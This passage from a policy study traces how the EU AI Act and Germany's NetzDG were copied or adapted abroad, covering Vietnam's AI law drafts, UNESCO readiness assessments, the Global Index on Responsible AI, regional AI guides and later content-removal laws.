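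The wording of Vietnam's AI law suggests that it drew on both South Korean and EU law. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines AI as the electronic execution of five human abilities: learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and the understanding of language. South Korea's AI Basic Act lists the same five in the same order. Vietnam's definition of an AI system follows the EU's, which mentions autonomy, adaptation after deployment, objectives and the same four kinds of output, in that order. The EU took most of these phrases from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so the phrases alone would not show which text Vietnam used. But the OECD's definition puts autonomy and adaptation at the end, and Vietnam's uses the EU's order.

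Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's note to clients, says many of the concepts were taken from the EU act. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie found many differences despite the similar terms. The drafts show how these differences arose. The table compares the EU act with the September draft, as Baker McKenzie described it, and with the law as passed.

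| | EU AI Act | Vietnam's September 2025 draft | Vietnam's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, with the highest banned | Four, with the highest banned | Three, plus a list of prohibited acts |
| Prohibitions | Nine specific practices | Included manipulative systems and live biometric identification in public without safeguards | Broad bans on deception, exploiting vulnerable groups and harmful fake content |
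| High-risk list | In annexes to the act | Government to update | Prime minister to issue and update |
| General-purpose models | Duties on all, and more for systemic risk | Duties on all, and more for systemic risk | No specific duties |
| Regulator | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | Science ministry and a National AI Commission | Science ministry, which leads for the government |
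| Maximum fine | 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | A percentage of global revenue, not yet fixed | Left to a later decree |

Vietnam's draft AI law moved away from the EU's in stages. When the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented a draft to the Assembly's standing committee on 17 November, it still banned an "unacceptable-risk" tier, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. A week later Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, reported a version that kept the four tiers but cut the duties on general-purpose models. It also dropped requirements that foreign providers register and keep data in Vietnam, and it set fines of up to 2 per cent of global revenue for repeat violations involving prohibited systems. The law passed two weeks after that, without the "unacceptable-risk" tier or the 2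 per cent figure.

The prohibitions changed in substance as well as in layout. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law a clear case of the Brussels effect, but notes that it lacks detailed bans such as the EU's on untargeted facial scraping, and that its broad wording gives local authorities wide discretion. The law also drops the draft's limit on live biometric identification, which could have restrained the police. It instead bans, among other things, using AI to make or spread false content that could seriously harm national security or public order, which has no counterpart among the EU's nine prohibitions. Tanzania's cybercrime act similarly lost safeguards and gained a speech offence.

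Vietnam's high-risk list stayed closer to the European one. Decision 33 of 2026 took effect on 15 August, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026). It names 46 kinds of system, as Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) also reported. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Publication de la liste des 46 systèmes d'IA à haut risque* (2026) gives surgical robots, tools that classify learners and automatic credit decisions as examples. The European Commission illustrates its own list with robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and credit scoring.

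High-risk AI systems in Vietnam need a conformity assessment before they go into service. A registered assessment organisation must assess the systems that the prime minister designates, while providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own or hire an assessor. The EU also allows self-assessment for most of its listed uses, although Baker McKenzie presents it as a departure from the EU's approach. Vietnam differs more from the EU on cost, because its law promises startups and smaller firms help with assessment fees, as well as free document templates and self-assessment tools.

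Vietnam also added a compensation rule that the EU act lacks. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. A hospital, for example, would pay for a diagnostic system's harmful error and could then pursue the supplier, perhaps abroad. The law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in Vietnam, and also a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system needs outside certification.

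How well any of this works depends on rules outside the statute, because 18 of its 35 articles leave details to later government regulations. Proposals for an independent committee failed, so the science ministry supervises an industry that it also has to promote. Systems already in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance, so it is too early to measure the gap between the law and its enforcement.

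### What Vietnam left out on general-purpose models

The September draft had borrowed heavily from the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. It would have required developers of these models to keep technical documentation, respect intellectual property and reduce risks. Developers of models that posed systemic risks would also have had to carry out adversarial testing, protect the models from attack and report incidents.

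The law mentions general-purpose models only in Articles 16 and 18, as technology for the state to build or support. It regulates developers, including anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model. They share a general responsibility for safety, and after a serious incident they must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. But no provision specifically requires them to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, publish a safety framework or protect its trained parameters from theft. A company that offers a chatbot in Vietnam is also a provider. An ordinary chatbot would probably fall in the medium-risk tier, where the main duties are to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content.

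South Korea's act, like the EU's, puts safety duties on systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Vietnam drew on both laws but left these duties out. Lack of expertise may explain the omission, since the ministry would have struggled to check a frontier developer's tests. Competition for investment probably mattered too, since the November changes eased several burdens on foreign firms. Vietnam also wants its own general-purpose models, including models for Vietnamese and minority languages, and strict duties would have applied to those as well.

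Emulation explains the first draft of Vietnam's AI law better than the final version. The ministry had little evidence that the EU's high-risk rules worked, because they had not yet applied anywhere. It started from the EU's structure, and Vietnamese interests then determined which parts stayed.

### Other laws and bills

Peru passed an AI law in 2023 and updated it in 2025. The law sorts systems by the risk they pose to rights and treats AI used in hiring or dismissing workers as high risk, with requirements for human oversight, record-keeping and transparency, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Peru has thus copied the EU's duties as well as its terms. But Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that analysts doubt whether the country has the oversight to enforce its rules.

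Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It has three levels of risk and bans uses such as social scoring and covert manipulation. It seems to borrow the EU's categories more than the EU's system of standards and assessors, so it is closer to copying only the vocabulary than Peru's or Vietnam's law is.

South Korea is the clearest case of borrowed vocabulary, and its act later served as a model for Vietnam. According to CEPA, the Korean act adopts the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before launch. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000).

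Most Latin American legislation that copies the EU's AI Act is still in draft. Brazil's bill sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of its high-risk provisions, but it was still a draft in June 2026. Chile's bill was before the Chilean Congress that month. Jose Luis Ambrosy, a lawyer in Santiago, told the International Bar Association that the bill combines stronger obligations for high-risk uses with supervised trials and measures for small firms. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* uses Chile as its example of a legislature emulating the EU law.

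Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 would cover developers, providers and deployers of AI, and includes rules on risk and impact assessments, human oversight and sanctions. In *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, Arias Rivera (2026) does not object to the bill's aims but worries that a small Colombian firm using a foreign model may have no access to the training data or internal tests it would need to meet its obligations. The foreign developer has that information but would be hard for Colombia to reach. The bill lets the science ministry, as the national AI authority, update the list of high-risk uses after public consultation, much as Vietnam's prime minister can. The bill was before the House of Representatives in August 2026, but its sponsors' party had left government shortly after they introduced it.

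By June 2026, Kenya and Ethiopia had introduced bills that ban AI systems posing unacceptable risks and set requirements for lower-risk ones. Kenya's would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. Nigeria, Morocco and Egypt were still considering whether to legislate. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u warn that these laws may go unenforced, like many of Africa's data protection laws, which have no regulator or one with too little money to act.

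The Colombian, Kenyan, Ethiopian, Chilean and Brazilian bills borrow more than the EU's vocabulary, since they propose duties or institutions, but none had become law by the middle of 2026. Among the enacted laws, Vietnam's takes the most from the EU, because it requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes into use.

### The dispute over a Brussels effect for AI

Two years before the EU AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that parts of it would spread both de facto, as firms applied EU rules abroad, and de jure, as governments copied them. They thought firms especially likely to apply the rules abroad to medical devices and some systems for managing workers. Governments, they wrote, might copy the rules to lighten the burden on companies that already comply, because officials assume that EU rules are good,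 or because the EU promotes its text in international bodies or rewards copying through trade. They thought copying especially likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, expected the Act to have less influence abroad than the GDPR had. Many countries lack the legal and technical staff to apply its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Companies may lobby against rules they find too burdensome, and politicians who want digital sovereignty may prefer their own law or an ally's. Almada predicted more variety in AI laws, though with shared concepts such as the OECD's definition of AI.

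A 2025 CEPA survey found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU AI Act, and that Peru stood out among countries that had legislated. Canada's bill had already lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The survey's explanations for the limited uptake are that the act is hard to follow, came before international agreement on AI risks, and makes companies pay for assessments before they earn anything. The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Switzerland had all chosen lighter approaches.

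Much of the disagreement arises because the sources count different effects and were written at different times. CEPA's article appeared before Vietnam and Kazakhstan legislated, and it gives most of its attention to large or rich economies. Greenleaf counts adoption by companies and copying by legislatures, but also includes under the same name EU law applying directly to companies abroad and international agreements or standards incorporating it. A country can be strongly affected by one of these and not by the others. For example, a Kenyan company whose system produces results used in Europe falls under the EU act whatever happens to Kenya's bill.

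The legislative record up to late 2026 supports Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction that some governments would copy the EU's AI Act, but not their reasoning about trade. Switzerland sells a large share of its exports to the EU but decided against the act's approach. Norway is adopting the act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it has already agreed to take over much EU market law. The new copies are mostly in developing countries with few AI developers of their own, which emulation explains better than trade does. Shipan and Volden similarly found that smaller American cities imitated more. Almada was right that capacity matters, but Kenya and Colombia drafted laws despite a lack of staff. The shortage is more likely to affect what those laws achieve.

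ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. The paper argues that the EU uses access to its market to make other governments adopt rules that raise costs for local firms and favour large Western ones. Its evidence comes mainly from data protection. It cites a study in which countries with EU adequacy decisions increased their digital trade by up to 14 per cent, and points out that Kenya, India, Brazil and South Africa adopted similar rules but had not yet received such a decision.

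That evidence shows that some countries accepted burdens in the hope of a reward they did not get, but it is weaker evidence that the rules themselves did harm. ITIF cites an estimate that restrictions on data cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1 per cent between 2013 and 2018, but most of South Africa's data protection law came into force only in 2020, and the GDPR has applied only since May 2018. The charge of coercion is also harder to sustain for AI laws, because the EU does not issue adequacy decisions for them and so has none to withhold.

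ITIF's concern about limited state capacity is stronger, and people who want regulation share it. Yilma and Mutung'u think Africa needs AI laws that start from how companies and governments there use AI. Arias Rivera also wants rules for Colombia. The data protection evidence in the previous section suggests that an unadapted law would most likely be weakly enforced, with compliance costs falling on the local firms that try to obey it.

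### Delays in Brussels

The EU has found its own AI Act hard to apply. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to a European Parliament briefing.

In mid-2026 the EU amended the act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to *EU AI Act implementation*, from the EU AI project ALFIE, the amendment also simplified obligations for smaller organisations and added the ban on sexual images made without consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes largely cosmetic.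 She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed this problem without solving it.

By its own dates, Vietnam's law already requires an assessment when a provider introduces a new high-risk system, while the equivalent duties in the EU law it imitates are a year away. Vietnamese assessors and officials therefore have no European enforcement to learn from and almost no finished European standards to consult. Countries with bills still under discussion are in the same position, and those that copy the EU's 2024 text may enact deadlines or duties that the EU has since changed.

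The delay has not yet stopped governments from copying the EU. Vietnam voted three weeks after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Colombian lawmakers introduced Bill 025 after the EU had agreed to it. Raposo's criticism helps explain why. Other countries have borrowed the tiers, the list and the division of duties between providers and deployers, and the delay leaves all of these in place. It probably matters more to governments that want to learn from results, since they now have a good reason to wait until at least 2028. It also helps companies that oppose a bill, because they can ask why Brazil or Kenya should apply rules that the EU has postponed for itself.

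### Pressure from Washington

American trade policy could more directly discourage countries from copying EU AI rules. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. Almada interprets a presidential action from that period as a sign of interest in resisting EU rules seen as unfair. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil whose subjects included digital trade and electronic payments. The country's AI bill was not a stated subject, but the investigation gives Brazil's government reason to be careful about imposing new obligations on American firms.

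The timing of changes to Vietnam's draft AI law hints at US pressure, but neither Dinh nor Baker McKenzie reports that Washington asked for them. In October 2025 the two countries announced a framework for a trade agreement that left commitments on digital trade to be settled. The November draft of the law dropped the registration and data-localisation requirements for foreign providers. Under the test that Simmons and colleagues set, showing coercion would require evidence that Washington requested those changes and that Vietnam made them in response. Vietnam also had its own reasons to please foreign investors. The United States did not prevent the law, which kept its risk tiers, its assessments and its requirement that foreign providers of high-risk systems have a contact in the country.

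## AI strategies, readiness assessments and regional guides

Few developing countries have followed Vietnam and Peru in passing a binding AI law. A strategy or a set of guidelines is more common, often produced with help from an international organisation. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 73 of 135 countries had a national AI policy or an equivalent by September 2025. Many of these governments have only a handful of officials who know the subject.

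### How UNESCO assesses a country

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is soft law. The members used it to ask UNESCO for a tool that would show each government how ready it was to carry out the Recommendation. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains that tool, which is a long questionnaire, and a plan for using it.

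UNESCO chooses countries that ask for an assessment or that its field offices propose. It seeks support from senior politicians so that ministries will hand over information. It also sets up a national team, which ideally includes UNESCO staff, an official from the ministry in charge of AI, people from other ministries, academics, civil society groups and companies. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the work and writes up the answers. Where money is short, one consultant may cover several countries.

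The project opens with a public event where UNESCO trains the team. A workshop halfway through deals with missing information, and another near the end collects comments on a draft report. UNESCO then publishes the report and works with the government on a roadmap that lists the institutions the country should build or strengthen. The government can ask for a new assessment later.

The questions fall under five headings: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure. Some require numbers, such as the distance to the nearest data centre or the number of AI doctorates per head, and UNESCO can fill in many of these from public databases. Others are about policy, such as whether the country has an AI strategy and, if so, whether the strategy has a budget, a body in charge, an implementation plan and provisions for monitoring. Another is whether the country has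 enacted binding rules or soft law on AI and, if not, why not.

UNESCO presents its readiness assessment as a diagnosis and says it does not aim to rank countries, but the questionnaire also works as a template. A team without an AI strategy can get most of an outline for one from the questions about what a strategy contains. That outline gives little attention to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. UNESCO launched the method in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and none of its headings concerns testing or securing such models.

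### Who pays, and what comes out

Three funders have paid for most of the assessments that UNESCO (2025) described to a UN commission on science and technology. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for work in 15 countries in three rounds. Japan paid for work in 24 countries, mainly to help African and small island states, and the European Commission paid for 18. The total is 57 countries if none appears twice.

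In 2023 UNESCO planned to help more than 50 countries design ethical AI policies, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. By November 2025 it was using its readiness assessment method in more than 70. That figure does not separate finished assessments from ongoing ones, and countries were still joining in 2026, so it is unclear how many had finished by the end of that year.

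The problems UNESCO reports from finished assessments are mostly shortages. Only 15 per cent of South Africans had basic computing skills, and Indonesia spent 0.2 per cent of its GDP on research and development. In Kenya, 17 per cent of the rural population had internet connections, compared with 44 per cent in towns, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. The recommendations are to train people, fund research, connect rural areas, collect data in local languages and agree on how ministries share data. Rules for AI companies hardly feature, possibly because the commission had asked about science and innovation. Even so, a government that followed this advice would mainly get better at using AI.

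UNESCO also runs AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network of more than 100 specialists from over 30 countries who advise governments on policy and legislation. In a similar arrangement in 2013, the same few consultants went from Tanzania to Lesotho and Namibia with a model cybercrime law.

### From assessment to policy in Chile

Chile's government published its first AI policy in 2021, completed UNESCO's readiness assessment in 2023 and published an updated policy in 2024. UNESCO's report, *Chile* (2023), begins with the questionnaire results and then summarises the concerns people raised in a national consultation.

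The assessment found that ministries did not coordinate clearly on data quality and sharing. It also found a lack of information about how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities. The 2024 policy addresses part of the second problem. According to Adams and colleagues, it provides for bias checks throughout an AI system's life and for training data that represent a range of social groups.

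The overlap is suggestive, but UNESCO's ideas were reaching Chile by other routes at the same time. In October 2023 the government hosted a meeting of Latin American and Caribbean ministers that produced the Santiago Declaration, which adopts all ten principles of UNESCO's Recommendation. Officials could have taken the ideas from the declaration, the assessment or the Recommendation.

UNESCO lists other steps that Chile took after the assessment, including an open-data standard, a relaunched data portal and a cybersecurity law that created a national agency. The data measures address the problem the assessment identified, but the cybersecurity law is a poor example of the assessment's influence because the government had sent the bill to Congress in March 2022, before the assessment took place.

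In other countries, the order of assessment and policymaking varies. Ghana launched its assessment to inform a forthcoming national strategy, according to CADE Project's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*. AI Spectrum India (2026) reported the launch of Kazakhstan's assessment in May, four months after the country's AI law took effect. Cambodia had an assessment report but still no final strategy, according to *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

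### The African and Southeast Asian texts

Regional organisations also publish texts that governments can use as models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares several of these texts with the EU's AI Act.

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. It is non-binding, though Okolo and Raji see it as groundwork for a binding regional instrument. Some of its wording resembles the EU act's, but it sorts risks differently. The EU asks how dangerous a particular use of AI is, while the African strategy groups risks by the kind of harm:

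- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water
- risks from the systems themselves, such as bias and misuse of personal data
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

A ministry could use these groups to decide what to worry about, but they would not tell it which companies must do what.

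Thirteen African countries had strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Several of them, including Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2021) and Rwanda (2023), published theirs before the continental strategy and cannot have used it as a model. Kenya's dates from March 2025, so its drafters could have. Influence is also hard to trace because UNESCO gave the African Union money and advice for the continental strategy and its implementation, drawing on 28 assessments in African countries. A drafter might therefore meet the same principles in a national assessment, the continental strategy and a visiting expert's advice.

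The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and is meant for companies as much as for governments. Its seven principles resemble the OECD's. It sets three levels of risk, which determine how closely people should supervise a system. A low-risk system can run with little oversight, a medium-risk one needs people to step in at certain points, and a high-risk one needs human control throughout. The guide has no tier for banned systems. It also contains case studies and a risk assessment form that companies can adapt, which makes it more usable day to day than the African strategy. Okolo and Raji warn that differences in wealth, political system and readiness among ASEAN's members may still limit its effect.

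Neither text does much about frontier models. The African strategy calls for safe and secure AI, but none of its four risk groups centres on the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced systems. ASEAN wrote its 2024 guide for what it called traditional AI and added a companion guide on generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary. A government that relied only on these texts could not require a frontier developer to test a model, protect its weights or report an incident.

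### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which its members adopted in May 2024, binds states that ratify it. They must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and assess and reduce its risks. The duties apply most directly to public authorities. States have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and national security activities fall outside the treaty. The treaty covers AI systems in general and has no separate rules for frontier models.

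Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, as did the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. By July 2025 it had 16 signatories, including those four but none of the five Latin American countries. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

The Latin American countries may yet join the AI convention. Okolo and Raji point out that eight countries outside Europe signed the Council of Europe's older data protection convention. Many of the developing countries in its cybercrime convention joined more than a decade after it opened. But the AI convention offers no practical benefit comparable to the cybercrime convention's help with investigations, so governments that want its principles can copy them without ratifying it.

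### The Global Index on Responsible AI

Adams and colleagues work at or with the Global Center on AI Governance, in South Africa. The second edition of their index covers 135 countries from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. Researchers in each country searched for laws, policies, guidelines, government projects and civil society activity, and a separate team checked the evidence. Together they assessed 376 frameworks, the index's term for laws, policies, strategies and guidelines.

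The index covers 17 policy areas, including children's rights, transparency, labour protection and public procurement. Its results show how far AI policy has spread and how little of it is enforceable. The index uses the term Global South for countries that the UN classes as developing.

| | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Policy areas covered per country, first edition | 2.5 | 8.2 |
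| Policy areas covered per country, second edition | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| Share of that coverage that is non-binding | 78% | 42% |
| Cases with evidence of implementation | 45% | 66% |
| Gains in enforceability between editions | 9 | 67 |
| Average score out of 100 | 27 | 55 |

Coverage in the Global South grew by 83 per cent, but 78 per cent of it is non-binding, so the average country there has binding rules in about one of the 17 areas. The group is mixed, including Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China. In Africa, frameworks of any kind cover only about a fifth of the areas.

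The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability, spread over the 21 EU members in the index. Without it, the North would have 16 gains instead of 67, compared with 9 in the South, which has far more countries. The gains in Europe came mostly from one EU decision, so they are not evidence that 21 governments separately chose binding rules.

Worldwide, 55 per cent of cases with a framework had evidence of implementation. This test is easy to pass, because any government action that puts the framework into practice can count, including a training course. Seventy countries had held courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring results. Of the three depths of adoption, most of this activity does not reach an institution with legal powers, let alone enforcement. The 55 per cent figure may miss some work, since researchers could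 count only what they found in public.

### How the index scores countries

A country's score is based 60 per cent on AI policy, 10 per cent on civil society activity, and 30 per cent on general conditions such as the rule of law, digital skills and data protection. Binding frameworks and broader coverage earn more points.

General conditions can add more to a country's score than AI policy does. South Africa scores 29.7, with 18.8 points from general conditions and 6.5 from AI policy. Kosovo scores 18.6 with no points for AI policy. The counts of frameworks are therefore more useful than the scores for studying how rules spread.

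The index also reduces a country's score if researchers find credible evidence that its government used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance. They found such evidence in 35 countries. The penalty is 4 per cent of the score for one category of misuse and rises to a maximum of 10 per cent for four or more. The maximum penalty lowers China's score from 48.4 to 43.6, still well above the world average of 35. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not reflect the severity of abuses, and that misuse is easier to document in open societies.

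The index ends before Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws, so it understates binding rules in the South as they stood in late 2026. It also takes its idea of responsible AI from UNESCO's Recommendation, so a strategy that a ministry bases on a UNESCO roadmap is likely to mention the topics that the index's researchers look for. Some of the rise from 2.5 areas to 4.7 may therefore reflect UNESCO's own work. It is unclear how much, because the index does not compare countries that went through an assessment with similar ones that did not.

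The index also does not measure frontier safety. About 30 countries gained a framework on safety and security between the two editions, nine of them in Europe through the EU act. These frameworks deal mostly with whether systems are reliable, secure and hard to misuse. The index does not assess the conduct of AI companies, so a high score does not show that anyone checks what frontier developers do.

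### Too little capacity or too little bargaining power

Two forewords to the index suggest why binding rules are scarce and implementation is weak. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, lists conditions that hold governments back. Most concern capacity, including infrastructure, money, institutional capacity and the ability to evaluate technology, but he also mentions bargaining power. Vilas Dhar, president of the McGovern Foundation, argues that countries in the South lack bargaining power because they depend on technology they cannot replace and because other countries hold the models, infrastructure and capital. He rejects the idea that they simply need to catch up.

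Dhar cites Peru's AI law and a Uruguayan law on platform work as proof that these countries have the skill to legislate. They do, but both countries also depend on foreign technology, so their laws count against Dhar's own explanation too. Uruguay's law gives delivery and ride-hailing app workers the right to bargain collectively and to receive written explanations of automated decisions. A foreign company needs workers in Montevideo to serve customers there, which makes it what Bradford would call an inelastic target. A frontier developer can more easily withhold a model from a country of three and a half million people. Lack of bargaining power may therefore explain the absence of rules on frontier models better than the absence of rules on local services.

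The lack of capacity is easier to see in enforcement than in drafting. About 38 of Africa's 55 countries have data protection laws with rules on automated processing, according to Okolo and Raji, and these laws bind foreign companies too. Governments can get outside help with drafting more easily than with inspections. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya, a private association, produced an AI bill, which critics said lacked effective means of enforcement. But a country can learn how frontier models behave without building them. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes a November 2026 paper from the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. With tests that native speakers help to write, a small government could check how well a model works in its own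 languages.

Some governments may prefer soft law. Japan has capacity and bargaining power and still chose a light approach. The index also found that no African country had a framework requiring the government to disclose its algorithmic systems, and only 31 per cent of European countries did. Publishing a list takes few specialists, and foreign suppliers have limited means of preventing it. Reluctance to face scrutiny explains the lack of disclosure rules better than the explanations in either foreword.

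To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which duties are dropped from a bill, and when. If ministries drop duties after estimating how many inspectors they would need, the problem is capacity. If they drop only the duties on foreign suppliers, after those companies or their governments object, the problem is bargaining power. Vietnam's successive drafts show which duties were dropped, but not who asked for their removal. Assistance offers another test. If capacity is the obstacle, countries that get help training and paying regulators should adopt binding rules more often than similar countries that do not.

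The African Union could provide a third test if it turns its AI strategy into a binding instrument. Leaving a market of 55 countries would cost a supplier much more than leaving a single country, but a common rule would not give any ministry more staff. If African governments then imposed duties on foreign developers that they had not imposed alone, lack of bargaining power would explain their earlier restraint better than lack of staff.

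## Copied content rules, from platform liability to AI labels

Most AI policy in developing countries is non-binding, but many of the same governments have binding rules on what people may post online. They wrote these rules mostly without donor help, using foreign laws as a structure to adapt and a precedent to cite when critics objected. The best-documented example of such a foreign law is Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG).

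### Germany's law and its followers

Germany passed NetzDG after its government decided that Facebook was not removing enough illegal hate speech under a voluntary code. The act applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. When a user complained about a post, the company had 24 hours to remove it if it was manifestly unlawful and usually seven days if the case was less clear. Companies that failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million.

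Free-speech groups soon worried that other countries would copy the act. ARTICLE 19 (2017), a British group, warned before the act took effect that it was already setting a dangerous example, and Human Rights Watch (2018) called it a dangerous precedent.

Justitia, a Danish think tank that campaigns for free expression, tried to count the countries that followed. In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Mchangama and Fiss (2019) found that 13 countries, plus the EU, had adopted or proposed similar rules. The follow-up, *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020), raised the count to 25, plus the EU. Twenty of the 25 were low- or middle-income countries at the time.

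The total includes very different degrees of influence. In 13 of the 25 countries, officials or official documents had referred to NetzDG. Nigeria and Cambodia are counted because their drafters had looked at Singapore, whose preparatory paper mentioned the German act. The other ten countries only had similar rules, some of which were probably not influenced by Germany. Kenya's guidelines on political messages took effect in July 2017, three months before NetzDG did. Australia legislated less than three weeks after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

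The figures for laws in force also need correcting. The 2020 tables mark 12 of the 25 countries as having rules in force, but by the report's own account those of Nigeria and Austria were still drafts. The tables mark Indonesia's regulation as not in force, although the government issued it in November 2019. Turkey's law was due to take effect within weeks, and Belarus, which has a blank entry, had passed a law in 2018. With these changes, 13 of the 25 had adopted rules that no court or parliament had since overturned.

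Officials who cited the German act often got it wrong. Malaysia's communications minister called it an "anti-fake news law", although it does not specifically cover false news. In Venezuela, the politician Elvis Amoroso said that social networks applying such penalties had seen positive results. He said this before Venezuela passed its own law in November 2017, but platforms in Germany had until January 2018 to comply fully with the German act. These governments were not learning in Shipan and Volden's sense, because they had no results to study. Austria came closer to learning in 2020, when it told the European Commission that it would act on the experience of the German and French initiatives, although France's Constitutional Council had struck down much of the French law that June.

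Mchangama and Fiss acknowledge that several governments on their list already restricted speech harshly and might have tightened their rules anyway. NetzDG may have changed how those governments defended their laws more than it changed the laws themselves. The count of 25 therefore overstates policy diffusion.

### What the copies left out

NetzDG covered only offences already in the German criminal code, and authorities needed a court to rule a particular post illegal before they could fine a company over it. Critics still objected that the act made companies the first to judge whether a post was legal. Many later laws kept the pressure on companies but dropped these limits on the state.

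| | Who can trigger removal | Deadline | Content covered | Other powers and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | Users | 24 hours, or seven days if unclear | Existing criminal offences | Fines of up to €50 million |
| Venezuela, 2017 | Nobody needs to ask | Six hours after publication | Hatred, including on political grounds | 10 to 20 years in prison for users |
| Vietnam, 2018 | A ministry | 24 hours | Propaganda against the state, insults to leaders and national heroes, and much else | Penalties left to later rules |
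| Russia, 2019 | The state regulator | At once, on notice | "Unreliable" information and disrespect for the state | Blocking by internet providers |
| Singapore, 2019 | A minister | Set in each order | False statements of fact | Compulsory corrections, fines |
| Turkey, 2020 | Users and courts | 48 hours | Listed offences and violations of privacy | Slower connections, data storage in Turkey |

Mchangama and Fiss note that no independent body reviews the authorities' orders in Russia or Vietnam. Singapore allows an appeal to the High Court, but only after the minister has refused to change the order.

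Turkey borrowed a clause from Germany's NetzDG and gave it a new purpose. NetzDG required each network to name someone in Germany who could receive legal papers. Turkey also required a local representative, but made that person answerable for legal matters and threatened to slow a network until it was almost unusable if it refused to appoint one. A Turkish government spokesperson described Germany as "our starting point". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, called the result the worst version of NetzDG yet.

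In 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act, which has no fixed 24-hour deadline, replaced most of Germany's 2017 NetzDG. In April 2026 the German justice ministry published a draft law on digital violence that relies mainly on civil courts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Germany's Draft Act Against Digital Violence*. Governments that copied NetzDG don't have to follow these changes, and those that used it mainly as a justification have little reason to.

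### Neighbours in the former Soviet Union

Shared legal traditions and the Russian language made copying easy among the former Soviet states. Russia created a register of banned websites in 2012 and required internet providers to block them. From September 2015, it also required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. Kazakhstan introduced a similar rule in January 2016, and Uzbekistan followed in 2021. Uzbekistan's regulator, Uzkomnazorat, even has a name resembling that of its Russian counterpart, Roskomnadzor. In July 2021, Uzkomnazorat restricted several foreign platforms, including VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, for breaking the data storage rule.

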